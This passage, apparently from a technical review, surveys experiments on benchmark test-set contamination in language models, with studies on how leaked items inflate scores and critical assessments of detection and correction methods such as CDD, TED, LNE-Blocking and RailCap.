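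Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a high temperature can expose contamination, because recitation collapses and robust reasoning survives. The collapse is well supported, but their models could not reason through MATH problems at all, so the experiment did not test whether robust reasoning survives. The difference is plausible, because a model that solves a problem can continue correctly from many different wordings, while one that recites may be unable to continue after a single unexpected token. But a high temperature also introduces errors into real solutions, so using it as a test would require knowing how much the score of an uncontaminated, capable model falls over the same temperature range.

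Longer solutions were harder to recite, especially at higher temperatures. For the largest model at 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. This pattern is much closer to a constant risk per token than to lock-in. A constant risk that leaves 55% of the outputs intact after 100 tokens would leave 9% after 400, whereas P in the lock-in example above falls only from 0.41 to 0.39 between those lengths.

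The researchers give two incompatible descriptions of how scores fall as solutions get longer. They sorted the problems into ten groups by solution length, from 15 to 1,949 tokens. In the main text, they write that scores fall roughly as a power law at high contamination and exponentially, down to the noise floor, at low contamination. In the figure caption, they write that scores fall exponentially for highly contaminated models at higher temperatures, that length has almost no effect on these models at low temperatures, and that scores fall much more slowly for less contaminated models.

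The caption is easier to reconcile with the other results. Unlike the main text, it separates the temperatures, and a factor of 40 at 1,000 copies implies that high contamination gives little protection at temperature 1. The main text matches the survival formula, in which an uncontaminated model's probability of reproducing the reference text falls exponentially with length, but that formula does not describe the share of right answers. A model with little contamination scores near the baseline at any length, so its score can hardly fall.

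*Causally Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Benchmarks*, an earlier workshop version of the study from 2025, reports that longer solutions need more contamination to reach the same score, but does not describe the shape of this relationship. All versions of the study report the same basic finding. A contaminated model may therefore recite a benchmark's short solutions while failing on the long ones, and an average over the whole benchmark would hide the difference.

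## Contaminated models with one to eight billion parameters

The models in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* had at most 344 million parameters and needed about 100 copies of the MATH test set in their training data before their greedy scores jumped. Larger models' scores rise with fewer copies, and on some tasks with just one. But developers usually train larger models on much more text, which weakens the effect of contamination.

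### Translation tests leaked into pretraining

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) leaked translation tests into the pretraining data of two models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They mainly scored the models with BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with the reference. Overlap with the reference is therefore both the benchmark score and the sign of contamination.

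A high BLEU score alone is not evidence of recall, because the source sentence limits how a translation can be worded. The clean 8-billion-parameter model scored 33.6 when translating from German to English.

To measure how much the leak added, the researchers searched the training data for the test sentences and dropped the roughly 10% of test items that already appeared there. They trained both models on the same 325 billion tokens. They then resumed training from saved checkpoints, replacing a small part of the data with test items, so each contaminated model shares its training history with the clean one up to the leak. The leaked items came from the 2023 test of WMT, an annual machine translation conference. The 2024 test stayed out of the training data and served as a control.

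The table shows BLEU scores for a leak 90% of the way through training. Each leaked item contained the source sentence and the reference, in the format of the test prompt.

| Direction | Parameters | Clean | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 1 billion | 26.5 | 27.3 | 30.0 | 32.1 |
| German to English | 8 billion | 33.6 | 37.2 | 42.6 | 47.6 |
| English to Czech | 1 billion | 14.1 | 15.7 | 17.6 | 19.9 |
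| English to Czech | 8 billion | 22.7 | 25.7 | 33.9 | 44.9 |
| Hebrew to English | 1 billion | 25.1 | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |
| Hebrew to English | 8 billion | 38.6 | 41.0 | 49.9 | 59.9 |

Across all settings, the inflation reached about 9 points in the smaller model and 30 in the larger one, and on average was 2.5 times as large in the larger model. Even a score of 59.9 is well below the 100 that perfect recitation would give. An average over the test set does not show whether the larger model recited some references and translated the rest normally, or produced translations slightly closer to the reference everywhere.

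### Better translation or recall

Test items are also good examples of translation, so a model might learn to translate better from them. If so, its score should also rise on the clean 2024 test. Kocyigit and colleagues found that the average gain after a full leak was up to 26 points larger on the leaked test than on the clean one.

Their detailed scores show that this depends heavily on the number of leaked copies. For four language pairs that occur in both tests (English to German, Russian and Ukrainian, and Czech to Ukrainian), a late leak of one copy raised the larger model's BLEU by an average of 2.4 points on the leaked test and 1.6 on the clean one. After 100 copies, the gains were 16.0 and 2.7. About two thirds of the one-copy gain therefore also appeared on sentences the model had not been trained on, compared with about a sixth of the 100-copy gain.

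The one-copy figures are rough because the researchers trained each condition only once and scores fluctuated between checkpoints. They are still a reason not to treat every gain from a leaked test as recall. Without the 2024 test, the one-copy gain would have looked like pure memorisation.

### One side of the leak, and its timing

Leaking only the source sentences or only the references had little effect. After training on 100 copies of the references alone, the larger model scored 35.7 from German to English, compared with 33.6 for the clean model and 47.6 when sources and references leaked together. A model can be trained on a reference many times and still not produce it if nothing in training connects the reference to its source sentence.

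However, the source and reference do not have to appear in the same document. In a test with one late copy, the researchers inserted them as separate texts. Scores rose more than with references alone, but less than with paired items. The effect was stronger when both texts fell in the same training batch, and the extra gain over references alone was larger in the 8-billion-parameter model. A developer who finds an answer file in the training data should therefore also check for the questions.

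The effect of early leaks mostly faded. When 100 copies entered 30% of the way through training, the larger model's German-to-English score peaked at about 70 and fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. Later leaks produced lower peaks but higher final scores. Spreading the copies evenly between 30% and 90% of training produced the highest final scores. This is also the most realistic case, since developers usually shuffle their data.

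Even 100 copies had almost no effect for three languages that the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. The leak changed the larger model's scores for translation into English from 0.1 to 0.7 for Acehnese, from 1.4 to 1.3 for Yoruba and from 1.5 to 1.8 for Wolof. An overlap test would have missed this contamination. But inflation does not always increase with skill. Among the languages that the models did know, scores rose more for translation out of English, where the clean models were weaker, than into English.

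### Paired models with and without test items

*HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes pairs of open models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same English web text, but one model's data also contained inserted passages, biographies and test items. The main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

The researchers randomly assigned each text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The items with 0 copies in the contaminated model serve as one baseline, and the same items in its uncontaminated twin serve as another. Apart from chance, any difference between items with different numbers of copies comes from the copies, because easy and hard items are equally likely to be assigned to each number.

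Most of the Hubble benchmark results report accuracy rather than overlap. For the commonsense tests WinoGrande, HellaSwag and PIQA and the exam questions in MMLU, the researchers computed the model's loss on each answer option and counted the option with the lowest loss as its choice, so the model generated no text. Among the standard benchmarks, only PopQA, a set of short factual questions, used generated text, which had to match the reference exactly, ignoring capitalisation. Those answers are so short that a match could reflect knowledge from elsewhere in the training data, so the uncontaminated twin is needed for comparison.

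In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. The gain mostly did not carry over to unseen items from the same benchmarks. Accuracy on unseen items improved slightly on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings, but fell on WinoGrande.

The results on altered WinoGrande items are stronger evidence of recall. WinoGrande items come in pairs that differ by a word or so and have opposite answers. An invented example is "The jug did not fit in the cupboard because the ___ was too big", where the answer is "jug". If "big" becomes "small", the answer is "cupboard". The researchers inserted only one item from each pair. The contaminated models did worse on the other item than on items whose pair they had never seen. This would be expected if the models had stored the inserted item's answer and chose it again after the change, but not if they had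 learned to solve the problem.

Changing the format had a similar effect. When the training data contained items as multiple-choice questions but the test presented them as sentences with the blank filled in, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Such a leak could therefore lower a model's leaderboard score.

The team also trained models on reworded MMLU questions, and these models did no better than chance on the originals. Even the uncontaminated 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, which makes this result less surprising. Still, it shows that the models learned few usable answers from the reworded questions.

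Tests that compare original and reworded questions can therefore miss a leak of reworded items. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports this problem in fine-tuned models. Its audit subtracts accuracy on reworded items from accuracy on the originals, and corrects the gap with a clean baseline. The gap averaged 0.187 after training on the test set and −0.012 after training only on the legitimate training set. After training on reworded test items it was −0.091, so the audit missed the leak. Without the clean baseline, the audit would have falsely reported widespread contamination on HellaSwag.

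In Hubble, the items left out of the training data did not work as a clean baseline for ELLie, a test of sentences with omitted words. Many ELLie items share their first sentence, so the contaminated models had seen items closely related to the ones left out. They scored over 50% even on items with 0 copies in the training data, while the uncontaminated models scored close to 0 on the test. Wei and colleagues concluded that ELLie was unsuitable for measuring how memorisation depends on the number of copies.

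For longer texts, the team gave the models the first 50 tokens of a passage and compared the next 100 tokens they generated with the original, using exact match and ROUGE-L. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss on Wikipedia passages differed from the clean model's at 4 copies, but exact matches became more common only at 16. Exact overlap therefore appeared later than the first measurable effect of the text on the model, much as in the MATH experiment.

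### Dose as a share of training text

The same number of copies had less effect in the Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. The inserted texts, including all copies, totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one.

One copy of a test set with 1.4 million tokens would make up 0.02% of a training corpus of 7 billion tokens, or one token in 5,000. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, it would make up about 0.00001%, or one token in 10.7 million. The larger corpus would need about 2,100 copies to reach the same share.

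*The Contamination Paradox* relates scores to both this share and model size. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) show in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* that model size is essential. They trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters on web text into which they had inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured accuracy from the probabilities of the answer options, so their study provides no evidence about generated text. Every model in the table was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

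| Parameters | Training tokens | Accuracy on unseen items | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

The share of the training data taken up by four copies falls about 13-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but the gain from those copies rises from 5.9 to 15.6 percentage points. The larger models have a greater capacity to memorise, which more than offset the dilution.

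When model size is fixed, training on more data weakens the effect of contamination. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies of the test data raised accuracy by 18 points when it trained on twice the usual 20 tokens per parameter. At 15 times the usual amount, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

Both translation models trained on 325 billion tokens, so the smaller one had about 325 tokens per parameter and the larger one about 41. The 2.5-fold difference in inflation is therefore the effect of model size when the corpus is fixed. If the larger model had also trained on 325 tokens per parameter, its inflation would probably have been smaller.

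A benchmark's share of the corpus also depends on both the number of items and the number of copies of each. Doubling the number of items doubles the share, but there is no obvious reason it should make any one item twice as easy to recall. The number of copies of each item per training token is probably a better measure for comparing benchmarks of different sizes. For a single benchmark, the two measures are proportional.

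### How later training weakens a leak

Bordt and colleagues attribute the effect of dilution to forgetting. In one experiment they inserted all the copies of the questions early in training and then continued on new text. After a further 100 tokens per parameter, even questions inserted 144 times gave no advantage. When they instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the advantage shrank but never disappeared, so complete forgetting required new text.

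Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, a step multiplies the parameters by 1 − ηλ. The fraction of an earlier update that remains is therefore approximately

exp(−λ × sum of the learning rates of all later steps)

At η = 0.0004 and λ = 0.1, weight decay removes half of an update in about 17,300 steps. The researchers found that models forget faster than this formula predicts, because later updates also change what earlier ones stored. Hubble's results support this finding. In its 100-billion-token training setup, weight decay alone would leave more than half of an update made a quarter of the way through training, but a model that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end.

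Bordt and colleagues also tested forgetting on the open model OLMo-7B. They inserted four copies of four benchmarks at an intermediate checkpoint, and accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, this gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points. The 1-billion-parameter version followed almost the same forgetting curve with about a sixth as many tokens, so the training needed to forget seems to grow in proportion to model size.

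It is less certain whether frontier models forget contamination to the same extent. The experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, and the argument that larger models also forget relies on a calculation based on weight decay. By that calculation, Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, but this doesn't show whether it forgot benchmark items in the other 90%. Meta's report on Llama 3 estimated that contamination may have added up to 8 percentage points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag.

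The timing results also show that a share of tokens is an incomplete measure of dose, because the same copies can have a large effect late in training and none early on. Results differ on which timing has the largest effect. Kocyigit and colleagues found the largest final effect when copies were spread out, and Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions spaced evenly through training. In Hubble, inserting all the copies in the last quarter of training led to more memorisation than spreading them over the whole run. This may be because Hubble's last quarter runs to the end of training and still leaves some space between copies, whereas the late translation leak was more concentrated and had more training after it.

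### Correcting scores with inserted test items

If the effect of a leak depends on model size, corpus size and timing, a developer cannot easily calculate it from the number of copies. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose measuring the effect in the model itself. The developer would insert some test items at known rates, keep others out, and use the difference between the two groups to correct the scores of other items that may have leaked.

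The method needs two estimates for each item i. The first, p, is the probability that the item was in the training data. The developer calculates a score from the model's token probabilities and uses the inserted items to convert it into p. The second, q, is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without contamination, estimated from how confidently another language model answers the item. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score over n items is

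(1/n) × Σ [p(i) × q(i) + (1 − p(i)) × y(i)]

For example, a correct answer to an item with p = 0.9 and q = 0.4 counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 instead of 1. An item that is certainly clean keeps its actual result.

The researchers tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens. They repeatedly drew samples of 500 test items, 30% of them contaminated, and tried to estimate the accuracy of the uncontaminated twin. They compared the combined formula with two simpler corrections, one that gives less weight to probably contaminated items and one that replaces every result with q. The table shows the typical error on MMLU in percentage points.

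| Contaminated items | No correction | Less weight | All replaced by q | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy items, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard items, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 15.4 |

The correction works well when heavily repeated items are a random sample of the benchmark. It fails when they are mostly easy, because the formula removes credit for answers the model would have got right without contamination. When they are mostly hard, the correction removes only about half of the error. A developer who does not know how an accidental leak happened may not know which case applies.

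With one copy, token probabilities hardly distinguish contaminated items from clean ones. The best score ranked a contaminated MMLU item above a clean one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 64 or 256 copies, it did so almost every time. The weak detection at low doses does limited harm, because the uncorrected error there is only 1.8 points.

Wei and colleagues found that spiking the training data with about 10 items was enough to calibrate p, and that Wikipedia passages often worked almost as well as benchmark items. Estimating q took several hundred items. The developer has to insert the items before or during training, so the method cannot be used on a model already trained without them. The simulation covered only exact copies, and a leak of reworded questions might leave a weaker trace in the token probabilities.

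## Fine-tuned models that copy leaked HumanEval and GSM8K solutions

Outsiders who suspect a leak usually have only the text a model generates, and they may not know in what form an answer leaked. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) propose a test for this situation in *Generalization or Memorization*. It compares a model's random samples with its greedy output, on the assumption that a model that has memorised an answer will keep generating it.

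### Up to 20 exposures during fine-tuning

The researchers fine-tuned four open models of about 7 billion parameters on leaked test items. They trained CodeLlama and CodeGen on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, and Llama 2 and Bloom on GSM8K. A HumanEval answer counts as correct if the program passes a set of tests, so a correct answer can differ completely from the published solution. The leaked items made up between about 0.01% and 100% of the training data, and the researchers trained the models on each item up to 20 times. They used LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

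When fine-tuning data contains leaked HumanEval or GSM8K solutions, the model is trained on them at the end of training, with little other text, so one exposure probably has a much larger effect than one copy in a pretraining corpus.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned CodeLlama on HumanEval mixed with 50,000 other code samples. As the model saw HumanEval more times, it solved more of the benchmark's problems, and the copied share of its output grew. Its score on MBPP, a similar benchmark absent from the training data, levelled off and then fell.

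The model's outputs also became more alike. The share of exact matches among them rose from 0.35% before the leak to more than 7% after one exposure. This figure measures how often the outputs match each other, not how much they overlap with the reference.

*LNE-Blocking* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) later measured overlap with the reference directly. It fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on summaries of scientific papers and compared their greedy outputs with the reference summaries. ROUGE-L rose from 0.145 without contamination to 0.253 in the last third of training for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.139 to 0.304 for the 14-billion-parameter model. On average, the models were still far from reciting the summaries.

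### The greedy output as a stand-in for the reference

Dong and colleagues count how many samples are close to the model's greedy output, because a memorised answer is probably the model's most likely output, in whatever form it leaked. They considered comparing the samples with the published answer instead, but that fails if the model trained on a variant, such as a reworded problem with a different correct solution.

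An example from HumanEval shows the advantage. The task is to add up those of the first k numbers in a list that have at most two digits. The published solution is a single line:

`return sum(elem for elem in arr[:k] if len(str(elem)) <= 2)`

One version of CodeLlama was instead trained twice on a variant that does the same thing with a multi-line loop. Five of the ten outputs that Dong and colleagues list for this model reproduce the loop exactly, and the other five also use loops. The outputs clearly agree with one another but would have shown little overlap with the published line.

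A second version of the model had trained twice on the published line itself. Most of its ten listed outputs have the same structure as that line, but none is identical to it, usually because the model named the variable x, a or e instead of elem. The outputs match one another exactly more often than they match the published line, since two pairs of them are identical.

The line is also a standard way to write this program in Python, so a good enough model might produce it without a leak. Memorisation is still likely here because the uncontaminated CodeLlama's attempts were long, varied and often wrong.

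### How CDD works

Dong and colleagues call their test CDD, short for Contamination Detection via output Distribution. It examines one benchmark item at a time:

1. The tester generates one greedy output and 50 samples at temperature 0.8.
2. For each sample, the tester calculates the edit distance in tokens from the greedy output.
3. The tolerance is 5% of the length of the longest sample. Lengths above 100 tokens count as 100, so the tolerance is never more than 5 edits.
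4. The share of samples within the tolerance is the "peakedness".
5. If the peakedness is above 0.01, the item counts as leaked.

Suppose a tester draws ten samples for a programming problem and the longest has 60 tokens. The tolerance is 0.05 × 60 = 3 edits. If the samples' edit distances from the greedy output are 0, 2, 3, 9, 14, 17, 21, 26, 33 and 41, three of the ten are within the tolerance, so the peakedness is 0.3 and CDD flags the item.

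With 50 samples, the smallest nonzero peakedness is 0.02, so one near-copy is enough to flag an item. But the tolerance is strict for short answers. Renaming the variable in the HumanEval line takes three edits if each name is one token, which exceeds the tolerance unless the longest sample has at least 60 tokens.

### Detection accuracy and false alarms

The researchers tested CDD on 2,224 pairs of a model and a benchmark item, and they knew for each pair whether the model had trained on the item. The table compares CDD with six other methods. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random contaminated item above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some methods give only a yes or no, so they have no AUC.

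| Method | Accuracy, code | AUC, code | Accuracy, maths | AUC, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of 13 characters | 0.484 | – | 0.564 | – |
| Shared runs of 13 tokens | 0.541 | – | 0.656 | – |
| Embedding similarity (closeness in meaning) | 0.524 | 0.571 | 0.592 | 0.668 |
| Perplexity (probability of the published answer) | 0.513 | 0.491 | 0.497 | 0.699 |
| Min-k% (probability of its least likely tokens) | 0.563 | 0.565 | 0.527 | 0.698 |
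| LLM Decontaminator (ChatGPT judges similarity) | 0.535 | – | 0.509 | – |
| CDD | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.706 | 0.846 |

CDD was the most accurate method on both benchmarks and the only one that stayed reliable when the models had trained on variants. The comparison somewhat favours CDD, because the researchers designed it for this task, whereas the word-run methods and LLM Decontaminator are meant for searching training data. Some baselines also had unsuitable thresholds. On maths, for example, perplexity ranked items fairly well, with an AUC of 0.699, but its accuracy was no better than chance.

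The published figures also allow an estimate of how often CDD gives false alarms. On maths, the perplexity method has an accuracy of 0.497 and an F1 score of 0.664. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are contaminated with the share of contaminated items that are flagged. A method that flagged every item would get these scores if 49.7% of the items were contaminated, so the maths set is probably about half contaminated.

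If half the test items were contaminated, CDD's accuracy of 0.706 and F1 of 0.765 on maths imply that it flagged about 96% of the contaminated items and 55% of the clean ones. On code, where its F1 was 0.694, it would have flagged about 65% of the contaminated items and 22% of the clean ones. The likelihood ratios are about 1.8 for maths and 3 for code, compared with 6.7 for the verbatim completions that Carlini and colleagues studied. A flag from CDD on a single maths problem would raise a 20% prior probability of contamination only to about 30%.

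Despite the false alarms, peakedness usually ranks contaminated items above clean ones (AUC 0.846), so a higher threshold would probably avoid many of these errors.

### Why a confident model can look contaminated

Dong and colleagues argue that when a model's samples are consistently identical or very similar, the most likely cause is memorisation. If a model gives its output tokens an average probability of 0.95, they write, the chance of sampling two outputs that share the same 100 consecutive tokens is about 0.005.

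The arithmetic is roughly right for one sample compared with the greedy output: 0.95^100 is about 0.006. But CDD draws 50 samples and needs only one near-copy. Even at 0.006 per sample, the chance that at least one of the 50 matches exactly is

1 − (1 − 0.006)^50 ≈ 0.26

Allowing up to five edits can only raise this figure. Shorter answers also match more often. At 25 tokens, which is closer to the length of the one-line HumanEval solution, a single sample matches with probability 0.95^25, or about 0.28.

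The result is also very sensitive to the assumed probability. At 0.995 per token, a sample matches the greedy output for 100 tokens with probability 0.995^100, or about 0.61. A model that assigns such high probabilities to its tokens gives nearly the same output every time, whether it memorised the answer or learned the method. Agreement between a model's samples and its greedy output therefore does not measure overlap with the reference answer.

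How confident uncontaminated models are depends on their training and on the task. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of choices a model has for its next token. This "branching factor" is exp(H), where H is the average entropy, or uncertainty, per token. A factor of 1 means the model has only one choice. Alignment tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, reduced the factor by 2 to 5 times overall. The researchers found that contamination did not fully explain the reduction.

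The six models tested had branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35 on science and technology questions. If every token had only one alternative, a probability of 0.95 would give a factor of 1.22, so Dong and colleagues' assumption is realistic as an average for such text. A probability of 0.995 would be unusually high.

However, an average can conceal higher match rates on easy items. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that only a minority of tokens in a model's written reasoning have high entropy, and calls these "forking tokens" because they determine the direction of the reasoning. Suppose a 100-token solution has only three forking tokens, the model picks the most likely token at each with probability 0.7, and every other token is nearly certain. A sample then matches the greedy output about 34% of the time (0.7^3). A simple arithmetic problem with one natural solution could easily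 fit this pattern.

The problem is worse where the format restricts the answer. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) point out that low variation between outputs can produce false alarms on multiple-choice questions. They also tested the related assumption that models are less uncertain about the next token in text they have seen. Detection based on this assumption had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.53 on four collections of pretraining data. The AUC was 0.93 on one medical dataset used for fine-tuning, but about 0.55 on another. All of Dong and colleagues' contaminated models were fine-tuned, so their results may not apply to leaks in pretraining.

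Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can also make outputs repetitive. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, including Dong, 2025) reports that models can settle into a narrow line of reasoning even on problems they have not seen. When the researchers added test items to the reinforcement learning data of two 7-billion-parameter models, CDD's average AUC was 0.51 for one and 0.50 for the other.

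Their alternative is to ask the model for a greedy answer, show it that answer and ask for a different solution. If the model's uncertainty follows a very similar pattern in both answers, the problem was probably in the training data. This raised the average AUC to 0.70 and 0.64, which is better than guessing but still weak evidence about any single problem. Unlike CDD, the method needs token probabilities.

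*No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) reports that CDD can also fail in the other direction, missing contamination in small models whose outputs do not collapse.

### ChatGPT's repeated answers on HumanEval

The objection matters most for Dong and colleagues' best-known result, that ChatGPT was probably contaminated with HumanEval. They tested two 2023 versions of the model with stricter settings, which required more than 20% of the samples to match the greedy output exactly. As controls, they used 90 easy problems published on the programming site Codeforces after the model's training data ended, and rewritten HumanEval problems with new function names, new example tests, and descriptions in German, French or Chinese.

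| Benchmark | Solved, older version | Flagged, older version | Solved, newer version | Flagged, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 61% | 24% | 72% | 41% |
| Rewritten HumanEval | 43% | 10% | 47% | 11% |
| New Codeforces problems | 6% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would high confidence in the answers. The model also solved fewer problems on the benchmarks with fewer flagged items, and a model that solves 8% of the problems will seldom generate the same program repeatedly. The rewritten set is the better control because the underlying tasks are the same, but the changes may also have made the model less confident. A more decisive control would be a set of new problems that the model solves about as often as HumanEval.

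### Scoring a model without its memorised answers

Dong and colleagues also proposed TED (Trustworthy Evaluation via output Distribution), which estimates how well a contaminated model would have done without the leak. It discards every sample within two edits of the greedy output, removes duplicates from the rest, and scores the remaining samples. The table shows the share of correct samples for one series of models.

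| Exposures | 0 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 21.9% | 25.7% | 55.3% | 84.6% | 93.0% |
| After TED | 20.9% | 24.1% | 36.4% | 32.1% | 30.8% |

The researchers report a 66.9% reduction at 20 exposures, measured against the inflated score of 93.0%. TED removed about 87% of the inflation above the clean score of 21.9%. Most of the effect came from discarding samples near the greedy output. Removing duplicates alone lowered the score only to 83.1%.

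TED works less well when a model has memorised an answer so firmly that nearly every sample repeats it. Hou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the GSM8K test set and applied TED with a wider tolerance they chose for this task. The clean model's sampled accuracy was 72%. After heavy contamination it was 99.5%, which TED reduced to 5%. The corrected score was much further from the clean model's accuracy than the inflated score was, because too few samples remained that did not come from memory.

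Their own method, LNE-Blocking, replaces the model's opening tokens with its second choices, then lets it continue greedily. It replaces more tokens when the average entropy of the original greedy output is lower, up to 4 for code and 7 for maths. With this method, the heavily contaminated Llama 3.1 had an accuracy of 48.8%, compared with 55.5% for the clean model under greedy decoding.

Both methods treat certainty as a sign of memorisation, so both can lower a model's score when it is certain of an answer it hasn't memorised. LNE-Blocking lowered the clean Llama 3.1's greedy accuracy on GSM8K from 55.5% to 47.5%. TED lowered the clean model's sampled accuracy by less, about 1.5 percentage points.

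### Errors that a zero average gap hides

Studies of these methods usually compare the corrected model's average accuracy with that of a clean model. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the LNE-Blocking paper, argues that this comparison can make a poor correction look perfect.

Suppose a clean model solves each of four problems 50% of the time. After a correction, the contaminated model solves two of them 80% of the time and the other two 20% of the time. Both models average 50%, so the gap between their averages is zero, even though the corrected solve rate is off by 30 percentage points on every problem. In general, if a correction method leaves the solve rate too high by δ on half of the problems and too low by δ on the other half, the errors cancel in the average.

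Let Δ(q) be the difference between the two models' probabilities of solving question q. The usual measure takes the average first and the absolute value afterwards, while the proposed one reverses the order:

gap between averages = |(1/N) × Σ Δ(q)|

per-question gap = (1/N) × Σ |Δ(q)|

The second measure can be zero only if every question has the right probability, and it requires many samples per question. When the researchers twice drew one sample per question from the same clean model, the results differed by an average of 0.190. With 50 samples per question, the difference fell to 0.041. Even a perfect correction would therefore not reach zero in practice.

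The per-question gap can also mislead when the clean model is poor, because a method that made the model fail every question would show no gap on the questions the clean model cannot solve. The researchers therefore sort the questions into 50 groups by how often the clean model solves them, average the gaps within each group, and then average across groups. This stops the hardest questions from dominating the result, but gives a group with only a few questions as much weight as one with hundreds.

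### Results on questions that leaked and questions that did not

Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the measures on Llama 2 7B, Pythia 12B and a small Gemma 4 model. They first fine-tuned each model on general instructions and GSM8K training problems to obtain a clean version. They then continued training on a mix that included 660 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and held out the other 659.

The Llama 2 experiment used ROUGE-L to compare each sample with the model's greedy output for the same question. Samples stayed close to the greedy output for leaked questions but spread over many different solutions for the others. This partly answers the confident-model objection, because the same model was much more repetitive on problems it had seen than on similar ones it had not. But the clean Llama 2 solved only about 22% of the problems on average, so it had few confident answers that could cause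 false alarms. The experiment does not show how large the difference would be in a model that solves most of the benchmark.

The table compares corrections for the contaminated Llama 2. "Inflation left" is the average amount by which question scores remained too high, and "damage" is the average amount by which they ended up too low. Inflation left minus damage is the gap between averages. Shortcut neuron patching suppresses parts of the network that seem to store memorised answers.

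| Correction | Inflation left | Damage | Gap between averages | Grouped per-question gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.352 | 0.028 | 0.324 | 0.326 |
| TED | 0.320 | 0.034 | 0.286 | 0.325 |
| Shortcut neuron patching | 0.209 | 0.031 | 0.178 | 0.248 |
| LNE-Blocking | 0.104 | 0.084 | 0.021 | 0.293 |
| RailCap | 0.121 | 0.042 | 0.079 | 0.191 |
| Failing every question | 0.000 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.490 |

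LNE-Blocking has by far the smallest gap between averages. Measured the usual way, with one sample per question, its gap was 0.0235, compared with 0.3192 for no correction. But averaging cancels most of the remaining inflation against the damage, and LNE-Blocking's grouped per-question gap of 0.293 is only slightly better than with no correction. TED's results in this experiment are almost the same as with no correction.

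RailCap, the researchers' new method, intervenes whenever a sample returns to the greedy output. It first generates the greedy output and records which token follows each run of four tokens. During sampling, when the last four tokens match a recorded run, RailCap lowers the probability of the recorded next token to that of the second most likely token, then renormalises. For example, suppose the recorded token has a probability of 0.90, the runner-up has 0.05 and all other tokens share 0.05. At temperature 1, the recorded token's probability is cut to 0.05, which becomes about 0.33 after renormalising. The sample can still follow the greedy output, but it is much more likely to leave it than it would be without RailCap.

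Some empirical evidence supports choosing the runner-up. Where the clean and contaminated models predicted different next tokens, the clean model's top token was the contaminated model's second-ranked token about half the time. Banning the recorded token altogether gave worse results, with a grouped gap of 0.219.

RailCap had the smallest grouped gap for all three models, whether the original questions or reworded versions leaked. It reduced the gap by 18% to 41%, so most of it remained. LNE-Blocking did worse than no correction on all three models when reworded questions leaked.

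RailCap does not distinguish memorised text from text that has only one sensible continuation. If a solution has reached "3 × 4 =", the greedy output continues with 12. RailCap lowers the probability of 12 to that of the next most likely token, which makes a wrong number equally likely. A stronger model gets more answers right, so it could lose more of them this way.

The per-question measures also need a clean version of the model, so researchers can use them to compare corrections in experiments but not to check the score of a released model whose training data is unknown. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) likewise criticises earlier work for evaluating corrections only by average accuracy, and proposes a correction that does not need a clean model.

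## Qwen2.5 and the MATH-500 benchmark

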